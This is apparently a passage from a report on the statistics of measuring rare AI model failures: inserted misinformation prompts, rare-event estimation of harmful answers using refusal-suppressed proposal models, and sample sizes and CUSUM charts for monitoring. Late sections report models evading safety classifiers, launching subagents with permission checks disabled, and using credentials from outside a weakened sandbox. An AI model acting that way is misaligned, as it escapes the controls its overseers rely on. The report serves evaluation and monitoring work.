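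A second experiment used about 3,000 longer traces of roughly 50 sentences each. At predetermined points in some traces, the researchers inserted prompts that promoted misinformation. After each sentence, they asked the model whether the false claim was true. They calculated a belief score by dividing the probability the model gave to "true" by the total it gave to "true" and "false". This score was usually close to 0 or 1. A three-state model correctly predicted whether the final score would be above 0.5 in 88% of traces for Llama 2 70B and 85% for Gemma 7B.

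The inserted prompts caused these changes, so the changes are not evidence of spontaneous switching. In simulations from the fitted model, the rapid shifts disappeared when the researchers removed the disturbances representing those prompts. The experiment is stronger evidence that an AI model can move sharply from rejecting a claim to accepting it than that it moves back and forth.

### Pushing a loop of generated text

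Disturbing a run can test whether a state persists, but the experiment needs undisturbed runs for comparison. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, had GPT-4o mini continue its own text for 30 steps at temperature 0.8. The software added each output to the context and kept only the latest 12,000 characters. Halfway through each disturbed run, it inserted text taken from late in another run, in one of eight doses from 20 to 400 tokens. Each dose had 200 runs, as did the undisturbed condition. At every step, the analysis converted the latest 4,000 characters into a vector representing their content and style, and assigned it to one of 12 clusters.

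Two undisturbed runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time. Kaplanski gives a 95% interval of 31.0% to 38.6%, based on 600 pairs. But the 200 runs, four from each starting text, form only 300 distinct pairs, so each pair was counted twice. With 300 pairs, the margin would be at least 5 points either way. This baseline rate is still far above zero, and an evaluator who ignored it could mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the inserted text.

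With 20 inserted tokens, 41.5% of runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed partner, and with 400 tokens, 67.0% did. The increase over the baseline was at most 32 points. The share of runs that ended in a different cluster reached 50% at about 40 tokens, but the interval around that estimate ran from 8.5 to 242 tokens because the starting texts came from only five families.

Moving to another cluster was much more common than staying there. At the largest dose, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster as soon as the text arrived. Of these, 32 were in the same new cluster at the end, 13 were back in the original one and 24 were somewhere else. Only 16% of all runs therefore made a lasting move to the cluster they first entered, and 28% jumped at once and ended outside their original cluster. (The paper gives 36% for the second figure, but that is more than the 34.5% of runs that jumped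 at all.)

These percentages depend on how the analyst defines a state. At the largest dose, the share of runs that jumped and stayed in their new cluster was 10% with four clusters, 16% with 12 and 39.5% with a method that finds dense regions by itself. In a larger set of undisturbed runs, that last method found only two dense regions, so a run that moves between two of the 12 clusters may still be in the same state. The clusters differed mainly in style, for example sentimental stories or technical tutorials, so none of these moves was into misbehaviour.

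The baseline of 34.7% measures how often two runs end in different clusters. It is not a switching rate, because this can happen either when each run keeps changing clusters or when the runs separate early and then stay put. The larger set of runs, which lasted 40 steps, points to early separation. A classifier predicted a run's late cluster with 77% accuracy from step 5 and 85% from just before the late period began, though part of this accuracy came from recognising the type of starting text. Measuring dwell times would require the sequence of clusters within each undisturbed run.

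How much history the software kept strongly affected how long a disturbance lasted. With the 12,000-character limit, the inserted text dropped out of the context after 10 to 15 steps. When 400 tokens were inserted, 28% of runs jumped and ended outside their original cluster under the limit, compared with 53% when the software kept the full history. With the full history and 1,500 tokens, 79% did so, and 51% of runs were still in the first cluster they had jumped to. The share still in that first cluster fell to 32% at 2,000 tokens and was 41% at 3,000. This dip mostly disappeared when the runs continued for another 50 steps, so run length can also change the apparent pattern.

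In other loops, each output replaced the previous text instead of adding to it. Inserted text then changed the final cluster in 90% to 98% of runs, mainly because the software made it the entire context. When the software included the inserted text in the model's input for one step and then kept only the model's own output, the figure fell to between 12% and 32%. An evaluator measuring how long a bad state lasts therefore needs to use the same memory settings as the deployed system.

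## Rates too low to count

Dwell times, like most estimates described so far, can be calculated only from runs that contain failures. If a model fails once in a million responses, 100,000 samples will contain no failures 90% of the time. By the rule of three, a sample of that size with no failures shows only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000, 30 times the true value. Other methods get failures from an altered model, a search that favours near misses, or a statistical model of the network's internal activity, and use them to estimate the original model's failure rate.

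### Importance sampling

Let P(o) be the probability that the model under test gives output o to a fixed prompt. With B(o) marking failures as before (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), the elicitation probability is the sum over all outputs

p = Σ P(o) B(o).

Let Q(o) be the probability that a proposal model, an altered model that fails more often, gives the same output. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(o) leaves the sum unchanged:

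p = Σ Q(o) · [P(o)/Q(o)] · B(o).

This is now an average over the outputs of the proposal model. An evaluator can therefore draw N outputs from the proposal model and calculate

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(o_i) B(o_i), with w(o) = P(o)/Q(o).

The weight w corrects for the alteration. If the proposal model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average, provided the proposal model can produce every failure the original can.

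Suppose a model has two possible harmful answers to a prompt, X and Y, with a combined probability of one in 10,000. The table gives their probabilities under the original model and two proposal models.

| Answer | Original | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| Y | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |

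With the balanced proposal, half of all outputs are failures and each has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is about 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001, the true rate. A hundred samples give a relative standard error of 10%, while direct sampling needs about a million for the same precision.

### How a precise estimate can be wrong

The lopsided proposal also fails half the time, but nearly always with answer X, which makes up only a fifth of the original model's failures. In 99% of tests with 100 samples, answer Y never appears. The evaluator sees about 50 failures with identical weights and gets an estimate of about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate, with a 95% interval from 0.000016 to 0.000024. In the other 1% of tests, answer Y appears, usually once, and its weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to about 0.008, 80 times the true rate. The estimates still average exactly 0.0001 over all tests, but no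 single test is likely to come close to that value.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts. If r is the proposal model's failure rate, the relative variance is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

The first term is large if the proposal model seldom fails. D measures how much the proposal's mixture of failures differs from the original's, and is zero if both models produce failures in the same proportions. For the balanced proposal, r = 0.5 and D = 0, so the bracket equals 1. For the lopsided one, D is about 3,200 and the bracket is about 6,400. Direct sampling has a value of about 10,000, so the lopsided proposal is still slightly better by this measure. But 100 direct samples would probably show no failures and give a correct but uninformative upper bound of 3%.

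A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few outputs have most of the weight. In the usual test with the lopsided proposal, all 50 failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 50. The check uses only observed weights, which, as Yang and colleagues note, cannot certify that a proposal covers failures nobody has observed. Repeating the estimate with a differently altered model is a better safeguard, because the two models may not miss the same failures.

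Long outputs make the problem worse. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the weight is the product of the per-token probability ratios. If the proposal model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% below the original's, the weight of that answer is 1/0.95²⁰⁰, or nearly 30,000.

### Harmful answers to 313 requests

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues first measured how much harmful behaviour can be missed by checking only one answer per request. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open-weight models. Each model answered every request once by always taking the most probable token, and 10,000 times by sampling at temperature 1. A small grading model scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

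| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B in small samples, but to more requests once each had about 1,000 samples.

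The last column depends heavily on the grader. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers 18% of the time. That error rate alone could produce the figure for Olmo. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their grader makes mistakes, but ruling out an error rate this low would require checking about 150,000 answers by hand.

Their proposal models were versions of the tested models whose internal activity they had shifted to make refusals less frequent. A stronger shift produced more harmful answers but also larger differences from the original, so they limited the weights in two ways. They mixed the token probabilities of the altered and original models, which caps each token's ratio. If the original contributes 20% of the mixture, no ratio can exceed 5. They also generated only the opening of each answer with the altered model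 and the rest with the original, so every later token has a ratio of 1. They chose the strength of the shift, the mixture and the switching point using 10% of the requests, then used one proposal model per tested model for all requests.

With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with the rates from 10,000 direct samples. The method reportedly needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, with 500 being enough for rates near one in 10,000. But direct sampling is a poor reference at that rate, because 10,000 samples contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The comparison also left out requests with no direct failures, so the remaining counts overstate a rate of one in 10,000 by about 60% on average. The evidence is good for rates around one in 1,000 and weaker for rates around one in 10,000.

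Angell and colleagues also tested for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, using two models and 20 leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

Each estimate took little compute, which also allowed a comparison of the 25 paraphrases of each request, which another language model had written without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate of harmful answers rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance, but direct sampling confirmed that the worst rewordings produced harmful answers sooner. Even a precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate when the same question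 is worded differently.

### Extrapolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri use an altered model without calculating any weights. They make a series of intermediate models by mixing the token scores of the original with those of a variant that rarely refuses:

z_α = α · z_original + (1 − α) · z_variant.

At α = 0 this is the variant and at α = 1 the original. They then measure the failure rate where it is high enough to count and extend the trend to α = 1:

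1. Start at α = 0.95 and go down in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 samples at each step, until at least half the answers comply with the harmful request.
2. Go back up from there, drawing between 13 and 100 samples at each step, until a step produces no compliant answers.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using rates below 50%.
4. Read off the value of the line at α = 1.

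If the rate is 10% at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8, the forecast for the original model (α = 1) is 0.1%. The method relies on the observation that the logarithm of the rate falls roughly linearly with α once the rate is below 50%. No theory guarantees this, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may fail in other settings. If the line bends between the last measured point and α = 1, taking more samples will not correct the forecast.

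Long-distance forecasts are also sensitive to chance. Suppose the rate is 10% at α = 0.3 and the evaluator finds one compliant answer among 100 at α = 0.45. A line through these two points gives about 2 in a million at α = 1. With two compliant answers at α = 0.45, the line would give about 5 in 100,000, which is 25 times as high. Fitting more points reduces this sensitivity. Stopping at the first step without a compliant answer also introduces a bias. A true rate of 0.5% enters the fit only if at least one of 100 answers complies, in which case it counts as 1% or more.

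The test used Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B and requests that it had not complied with in 100 samples. The task was to separate requests that produced at least one compliant answer in 100,000 samples from those that produced none. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples. This doesn't show that the forecast rates are accurate, because forecasts that were all ten times too high would sort the requests equally well. Extrapolation also did better than importance sampling, but in that comparison the samples came straight from the altered variant, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights. So the result doesn't show which method is better when both are used at their best.

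### Training a proposal model

Altering a model by hand works if the evaluator already has examples of the failure. Yang and colleagues address events so rare that the evaluator has no examples. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the proposal model in 300 rounds. In each round, the model generates a batch of texts and is then trained to raise a proxy that correlates with the event, while a penalty limits how far it moves from the original model. The penalty becomes stronger when the observed importance weights grow too uneven.

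They tested it on 319 events, most of which consisted of a particular token appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Such events are harmless, but their true rates are easy to calculate. At each step of an ordinary run, the model's output includes the probability of that token, even if the software draws a different one. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every run. For one event with a rate of 4 in a billion, about a million runs gave a relative standard error of 0.74%. Counting occurrences would have taken more than 4 trillion runs to reach the same precision.

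The target was that 95% of repeated estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true rate, p. Direct sampling needs about 3/p samples to reach it, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. For ten events with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in 50-token texts from GPT-2, direct sampling needed about 92 million texts on average. Importance sampling with trained proposals needed about 1,100, plus 38,400 for training. Including training, it took about 950 times less compute than direct sampling.

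For more common events, the training used more compute than it saved. The table shows five of the ten events that required three words to appear within ten tokens, in a fixed order or in any order. A compute saving below 1 means importance sampling took longer than direct sampling.

| Words required | True rate | Direct samples | Proposal samples | Saving in samples | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
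| the, was, and (in order) | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 12 | 0.02 |
| the, was, people (in order) | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 113 | 0.42 |
| the, was, village (any order) | 1 in 12,400 | 37,162 | 640 | 58 | 0.56 |
| the, was, connect (any order) | 1 in 270,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196 | 11 |
| the, was, connect (in order) | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35 |

Importance sampling needed fewer samples for all ten events but more compute for six of them. The event rate below which it saves compute depends partly on how many estimates share one proposal. Yang and colleagues trained a new proposal for every event, while Angell and colleagues used one for hundreds of requests. The rate also depends on the tolerance. A stricter tolerance requires more direct samples, so training a proposal saves compute even for more frequent events.

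The results come from small models, GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters, and the savings were generally smaller on Gemma. Misbehaviour also rarely has a proxy as convenient as the probability of a single token. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition, such as an agent issuing a delete command when the failure of interest is deleting important data without permission. A condition that is too broad only wastes samples, but one that leaves out some kinds of failure is more dangerous because training may make those failures even rarer, as with answer Y in the lopsided proposal.

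### Tilted distributions and path sampling

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a method from statistical physics that needs no altered model. It requires a score φ(o) for each output, such as how hard the text is to read. The tilted distribution favours outputs with extreme scores:

P_λ(o) = e^(−λφ(o)) P(o) / Z(λ).

Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ gives more weight to high scores, and a positive λ gives more weight to low ones. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, setting λ to −5 would raise their mean by 5. Scores more than five standard deviations above the original mean normally occur about three times in ten million outputs, but they would then make up half the sample.

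A language model can't generate text from the tilted distribution one token at a time, because the score depends on the finished text. Path sampling gets there by revising a complete text repeatedly:

1. Choose a random position in the current text and delete everything after it.
2. Have the original model write a new ending.
3. Calculate the score of the new text. If all texts have the same length, accept the new version with probability min(1, e^(−λ(φ_new − φ_old))), and otherwise keep the old one.

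With λ = −1, a version with a higher score always replaces the old one, and a version that scores 2 points lower replaces it 14% of the time. After many steps, the texts follow the tilted distribution. Successive texts share their openings, so these samples have a design effect too.

The last stage combines samples from several values of λ, and usually some direct samples, into one estimate for the original model. Each text gets the weight

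w(o) = 1 / Σ_k a_k e^(−λ_k φ(o)) / Z(λ_k),

where the division applies before the sum is inverted and a_k is the share of samples drawn with λ_k. The original probability P(o) cancels out, so the evaluator doesn't need token probabilities. The constants Z are unknown, but each is itself an average that the same samples can estimate. The software solves for all of them together.

The experiments in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* used TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters trained on children's stories. It continued one opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. The researchers scored texts by their log-probability and by a readability index that rises with characters per word and words per sentence. For each score, they compared about 4 million direct samples with about 8 million from path sampling. The two methods generated a similar number of tokens because each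 path-sampling revision rewrote only half the text on average. Path sampling produced many texts in score ranges where direct sampling had found none. The paper's lay summary gives an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion for the rarest.

Nobody can check a rate this low by counting. Dorman and colleagues compared estimates from the first half of each chain of revisions with those from the full chain. Some estimates in the tails changed by nearly their full value, so the researchers consider them probably correct to within an order of magnitude.

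Many of the texts with extreme readability scores repeated a syllable dozens of times, which produced very long words. The index rated them extremely hard to read because it measures word length, not because the prose was difficult. The model gave these texts a high probability, and they resemble the repetition loops described earlier. A search for rare high scores will also find outputs that score high only because of a flaw in the index, so someone has to read them before interpreting the rate.

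Yang and colleagues tested path sampling on five token events whose rates they knew, steering it with the average log-probability of the token.

| True rate | Path sampling | Trained proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 | 6.2 in 10,000 |
| 1.1 in 100,000 | 0.7 in 100,000 | 0.7 in 100,000 |
| 1.8 in a million | no events found | 2.4 in a million |
| 1.2 in 10 million | no events found | 0.9 in 10 million |
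| 1.4 in 100 million | no events found | 1.3 in 100 million |

Path sampling found nothing below about one in 100,000, even with 38% more compute by their accounting. They point out that the chains can miss an event entirely and still pass the usual test of convergence. The comparison is not conclusive, because the developers of one method ran both and did not tune the range of λ to each event. The result probably differs from that of the story experiment because a readability score can rise a little with each revision, while a token is either present or absent.

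### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting methods also move towards the event gradually. Let s be a score that measures closeness to the event, which occurs when s reaches τ. For a series of rising levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K = τ,

P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

If each of six factors is 10%, the event has a probability of one in a million, but each step is common enough to measure. An evaluator might start with 1,000 samples and set L₁ so that the top 100 pass it. The evaluator discards the rest, copies the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 again, and varies the copies at random while keeping their scores above L₁. The next level is the score that the top 100 of these reach, and so on up to τ. If the copies at each level were independent, the relative standard error would be √(6 × 9/1,000), or 23%. Direct sampling would need about 19 million samples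 for that precision, while splitting needs 6,000 plus the extra steps that vary the copies.

The method needs a score with intermediate levels, so it cannot start from a pass/fail mark. Even with such a score, the product of the factors will be too low if most failures develop from answers that look safe until the last sentence, because the method will give those partial answers low scores and discard them at an early level.

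Copying can also make samples less varied. Yang and colleagues tried a related method that copies the most promising partial texts as the model writes. On ten token events with rates between one in a million and one in a billion, the method was on average 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling. The copies descended from a few high-scoring openings, so they covered only a few of the ways the token could appear.

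### Single tokens and activation extrapolation

Much of this work on language models goes back to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center. Wu and Hilton posed a simpler problem with a known answer. A model reads a random input and always outputs its highest-scoring token, and the task is to estimate how often that token is a particular one, such as a word that almost never scores highest. Only the input is random, so a rate of one in a million means that one input in a million produces the token every time. This is an extreme case of fixed differences between prompts.

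The tests used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as computer code or Spanish words. Each combination of model and input type had 256 target tokens, which the model produced at rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could call the model only 65,536 times, which is too few for direct sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

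Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the token. The others were forms of activation extrapolation, which Wu and Hilton introduced. These methods fit a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculate how much of that distribution would lead to the target token, so the evaluator doesn't have to find an input that produces it.

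Their main version splits each activity pattern just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 recorded patterns, this would give 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that produce the token. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

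Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both beat the baseline that represented direct sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because a search for inputs that produce the rare output can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability can be estimated by treating the codes as random. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret trigger might pose a similar difficulty. They acknowledge that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since a developer who worried about one could block it.

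### How the measure of error changed the ranking

The ranking of these methods depends on how the evaluation counts errors. If p is the true rate and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton used the loss

p/q − log(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned because its search had found no suitable inputs. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. A real evaluator couldn't do this, because the true rate is what they are trying to find.

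Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July, replaced this loss with one that stays finite at zero:

loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q.

The small constant ε prevents the infinite penalty, and α sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates. At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes estimates that are too low and too high by the same factor about equally. At larger values, it penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The loss is smallest when the estimate equals the true rate. An additional factor keeps the more common events from dominating the average over many tokens.

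They also introduced a splitting method that works on internal activity instead of text. It measures closeness to the event as the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the event occurs when the difference reaches zero. With nearly equal penalties and no adjustment of the estimates, this method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. Importance sampling, which performed best in 2024, no longer had the lowest loss on any of the three.

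Activation extrapolation beat splitting when the loss penalised underestimates much more than overestimates. Such a loss favours activation extrapolation because the method tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. An evaluator deciding whether to release a dangerous model might accept this bias, but one who has to investigate every alarm might prefer splitting.

The new method samples from a distribution fitted to the recorded activity. This distribution can include patterns that no text would produce, and a poor fit led to some severe underestimates. The reference rates are also uncertain at the bottom of the range, where a rate of one in a billion means about four occurrences among 4.3 billion inputs and has a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe the results as diagnostic evidence that needs checking against real inputs.

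### What each method requires

The methods differ most in the access they need, which often decides the choice before accuracy does.

| Method | Access to the model | Altered model | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities from both models | Yes | The proposal covers all common kinds of failure |
| Extrapolation between models | Token scores from both models at every step | Yes | The logarithm of the rate follows a straight line |
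| Path sampling | Text only, if the model can continue a partial answer | No | The score rises gradually towards the event |
| Splitting | A way to vary samples that passed a level | No | The score measures closeness to the event |
| Activation extrapolation | Internal activity | No | The fitted distribution holds far from the data |

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers is therefore mostly limited to path sampling. Developers can use everything in the table. They often also have earlier versions of a model with less safety training, which can serve as altered models.

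When identifying a behaviour takes judgement, every method also needs a grader that is reliable at very low rates. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, even perfect importance sampling will estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate as about one in 1,000. Path sampling can also require millions of grades. Dorman and colleagues suggest steering the search with a score that is easier to compute and correlates with the behaviour.

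The experiments covered single answers or short texts, so they provide no evidence about bad states that develop during a long run. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with a simulated user, in which the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its responses. A run of 20 responses, each with a weight of 2, would have a weight of about a million. Extrapolation between models avoids this multiplication, and Pernice and Aranguri propose applying it to whole conversations, but they tested it only on single requests.

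Evaluators can first try a method on failures common enough to count directly. Passing that test is necessary but not sufficient. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, path sampling was accurate at a rate of 6 in 10,000 but found nothing at 2 in a million. At rates too low to check by direct sampling, agreement between importance sampling and extrapolation would be better evidence than a narrow interval from either, because importance sampling fails by missing kinds of failure, while extrapolation fails by misjudging a trend.

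## How many samples show a real rise

Developers usually want to know whether a new version fails more often than the old one, or whether a deployed model has become worse since last month. These comparisons need large samples because both failure rates have sampling error and the difference between them is often smaller than either rate.

### Comparing two rates

Let p₁ be the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. With independent responses, an evaluator needs about

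n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

responses from each model. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate of a two-sided test at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The squared sum is 7.85. For a rise from 1% to 2%, n is 7.85 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300.

| Old rate | New rate | Responses per model | Expected failures at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 | 23 |
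| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 23 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 | 77 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 | 24 |

The last column hardly changes between the four doublings. For small rates, the formula reduces to

n p₁ ≈ 7.85 (r + 1)/(r − 1)²,

where r is the ratio of the new rate to the old. Detecting a doubling therefore takes about 24 expected failures at the old rate, however low that rate is. With only five expected failures, the same test would notice a doubling about a quarter of the time.

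Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a real rate of this size. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks or, very rarely, launched subagents with permission checks disabled. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, Anthropic would need about 235,000 monitored completions from each version to detect a doubling. If the rate were lower, it would need more.

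Showing an improvement takes as many samples, and the 24 failures then have to come from the better model. Kaur calculated the power of eight safety test suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. Reaching 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model, or 3,679 with a one-sided test. Half of the suites had enough prompts to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

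A developer who already knows the old rate needs a sample only from the new model:

n = [1.96√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 0.84√(p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses this version to plan tests of how often grader models change their verdicts. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes 185 items, compared with about 430 per model when both rates are unknown. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives about 980 responses. These smaller samples are enough only if the old rate was measured precisely and under the same conditions.

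With very few failures, an exact calculation is safer than these formulas. If the old model fails twice and the new one six times in equally large samples, the observed failure rate has tripled. If the two models are equally good, each of the eight failures is equally likely to come from either, so the chance that six or more come from the new model is (28 + 8 + 1)/256, a one-sided p-value of 0.14. With five failures and fifteen, the same tripling would be significant in a two-sided test.

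### Anthropic's sandbox test

In November 2026 Anthropic published results for five models tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate an agent. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The rate was 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for the new Mythos 5.2.

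The two-rate formula requires about 120,000 scenarios per model to distinguish 3.1% from 3.3%, but only about 17 to distinguish 39% from 3.3%. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, raises the 17 to 21. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios, which is easily enough to detect the large falls from Mythos 5 to 5.1 and from 5.1 to 5.2, but far too few to rank Mythos 5.2 against Opus 5.5.

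If each model faced 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 failed in about 56 and Opus 5.5 in about 59. The 95% interval for the difference in failure rates runs from 0.9 percentage points in Opus's favour to 1.3 in Mythos's. The data are therefore consistent with equal rates or with a moderate advantage for either model.

Giving both models the same scenarios allows a paired test, which uses only the scenarios where one model failed and the other did not. In the most favourable case, where Opus 5.5 fails in every scenario that Mythos 5.2 does and a few more, detecting the difference would still take about 4,000 scenarios.

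The evidence for a gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 is weaker. With 1,800 independent scenarios per model, the p-value is about 0.007. If many scenarios were variations on a few templates, a design effect of only 2 would raise the p-value to 0.06.

### Trends over several versions

A slow rise may be too small to detect between any two neighbouring versions. The Cochran-Armitage test uses the whole series. Let version i have position t_i in the series and x_i failures in n_i responses, and let p̄ be the failure rate of all N responses together. The test statistic is

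z = Σ t_i (x_i − n_i p̄) / √( p̄(1 − p̄) [Σ n_i t_i² − (Σ n_i t_i)²/N] ).

If five versions have 10, 12, 15, 18 and 20 failures in 1,000 responses each, the overall rate is 1.5%, and the expected count for each version is 15 if the rate did not change. With positions from −2 to 2, the trend test's numerator is 10 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 10 = 26 and its denominator is 12.2, which gives z = 2.14 and a two-sided p-value of 0.03. Comparing only the first and last versions gives a p-value of 0.07, and a general test for any difference among the five gives 0.33. The trend test is more sensitive because it tests only for a steady rise or fall, so it could miss a rate that rose and then fell back.

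Logistic regression fits the same series with log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt. In this fit, the odds of failure rise by about 20% per version, with a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 40%. The regression can also include the topic of each prompt or the version of the grader, so that a change in either is not mistaken for a change in the model.

Both methods assume independent responses. If each set of 1,000 responses came from 100 newly drawn prompts with 10 samples each, and samples of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9, the z-value would fall to 1.55 and the p-value would rise to 0.12. Using the same 100 prompts for every version avoids much of this loss, because a difficult prompt then raises every version's count.

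Sampling more responses cannot remove differences caused by each training run's random seed. An evaluator who suspects such differences can treat each version as a single observation. If the versions were in random order, there would be only a 1 in 120 chance of all five rates rising in sequence, so the steady rise is still evidence of a trend.

This argument does not apply to checkpoints saved during a single training run. Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, so the failure rate can drift up or down by chance. If a rise and a fall are equally likely at each step, the rate has a 1 in 16 chance of rising four times in a row. Repeating the training run with other seeds is the better way to test whether the training data caused the rise.

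### Twenty looks at the data

A team that tests a fresh sample every week at the 5% level will have a false alarm in 5% of weeks. Over 20 weeks, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The figure is the same for a team that tests one new model for 20 unrelated behaviours. Dividing the 5% level by 20, so that each test uses 0.25%, brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to just under 5%. This requires a sample 1.9 times as large, about 4,400 responses per model to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

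Some teams instead add to one growing sample and repeat the test on the total. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the chance of at least one false alarm across 20 equally spaced tests is about 25%. But that chance keeps growing with each further test.

### Charts that watch for a change

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed models need the kind of monitoring factories use on production lines. Each interaction is scored, for example on whether the response was unsafe, and an alarm sounds when a running statistic passes a threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection.

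The classic method is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. After each response, the monitor updates a total S:

S_new = max(0, S_old + w).

For detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, w is log(0.02/0.01) = 0.69 after a failure and log(0.98/0.99) = −0.010 after a pass. With an alarm threshold of 4, six failures close together are enough to trigger the alarm. While the rate stays at 1%, a false alarm occurs about once in 19,000 responses. After a rise to 2%, the alarm takes about 800 responses on average. Raising the threshold to 6 reduces false alarms to about one in 140,000 responses but lengthens the average delay to about 1,300.

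These figures depend on an accurate baseline. If the normal rate is really 1.2%, the chart with a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm about every 6,000 responses. An evaluator needs about 2,500 earlier responses to get a standard error of 0.2 percentage points on a 1% baseline.

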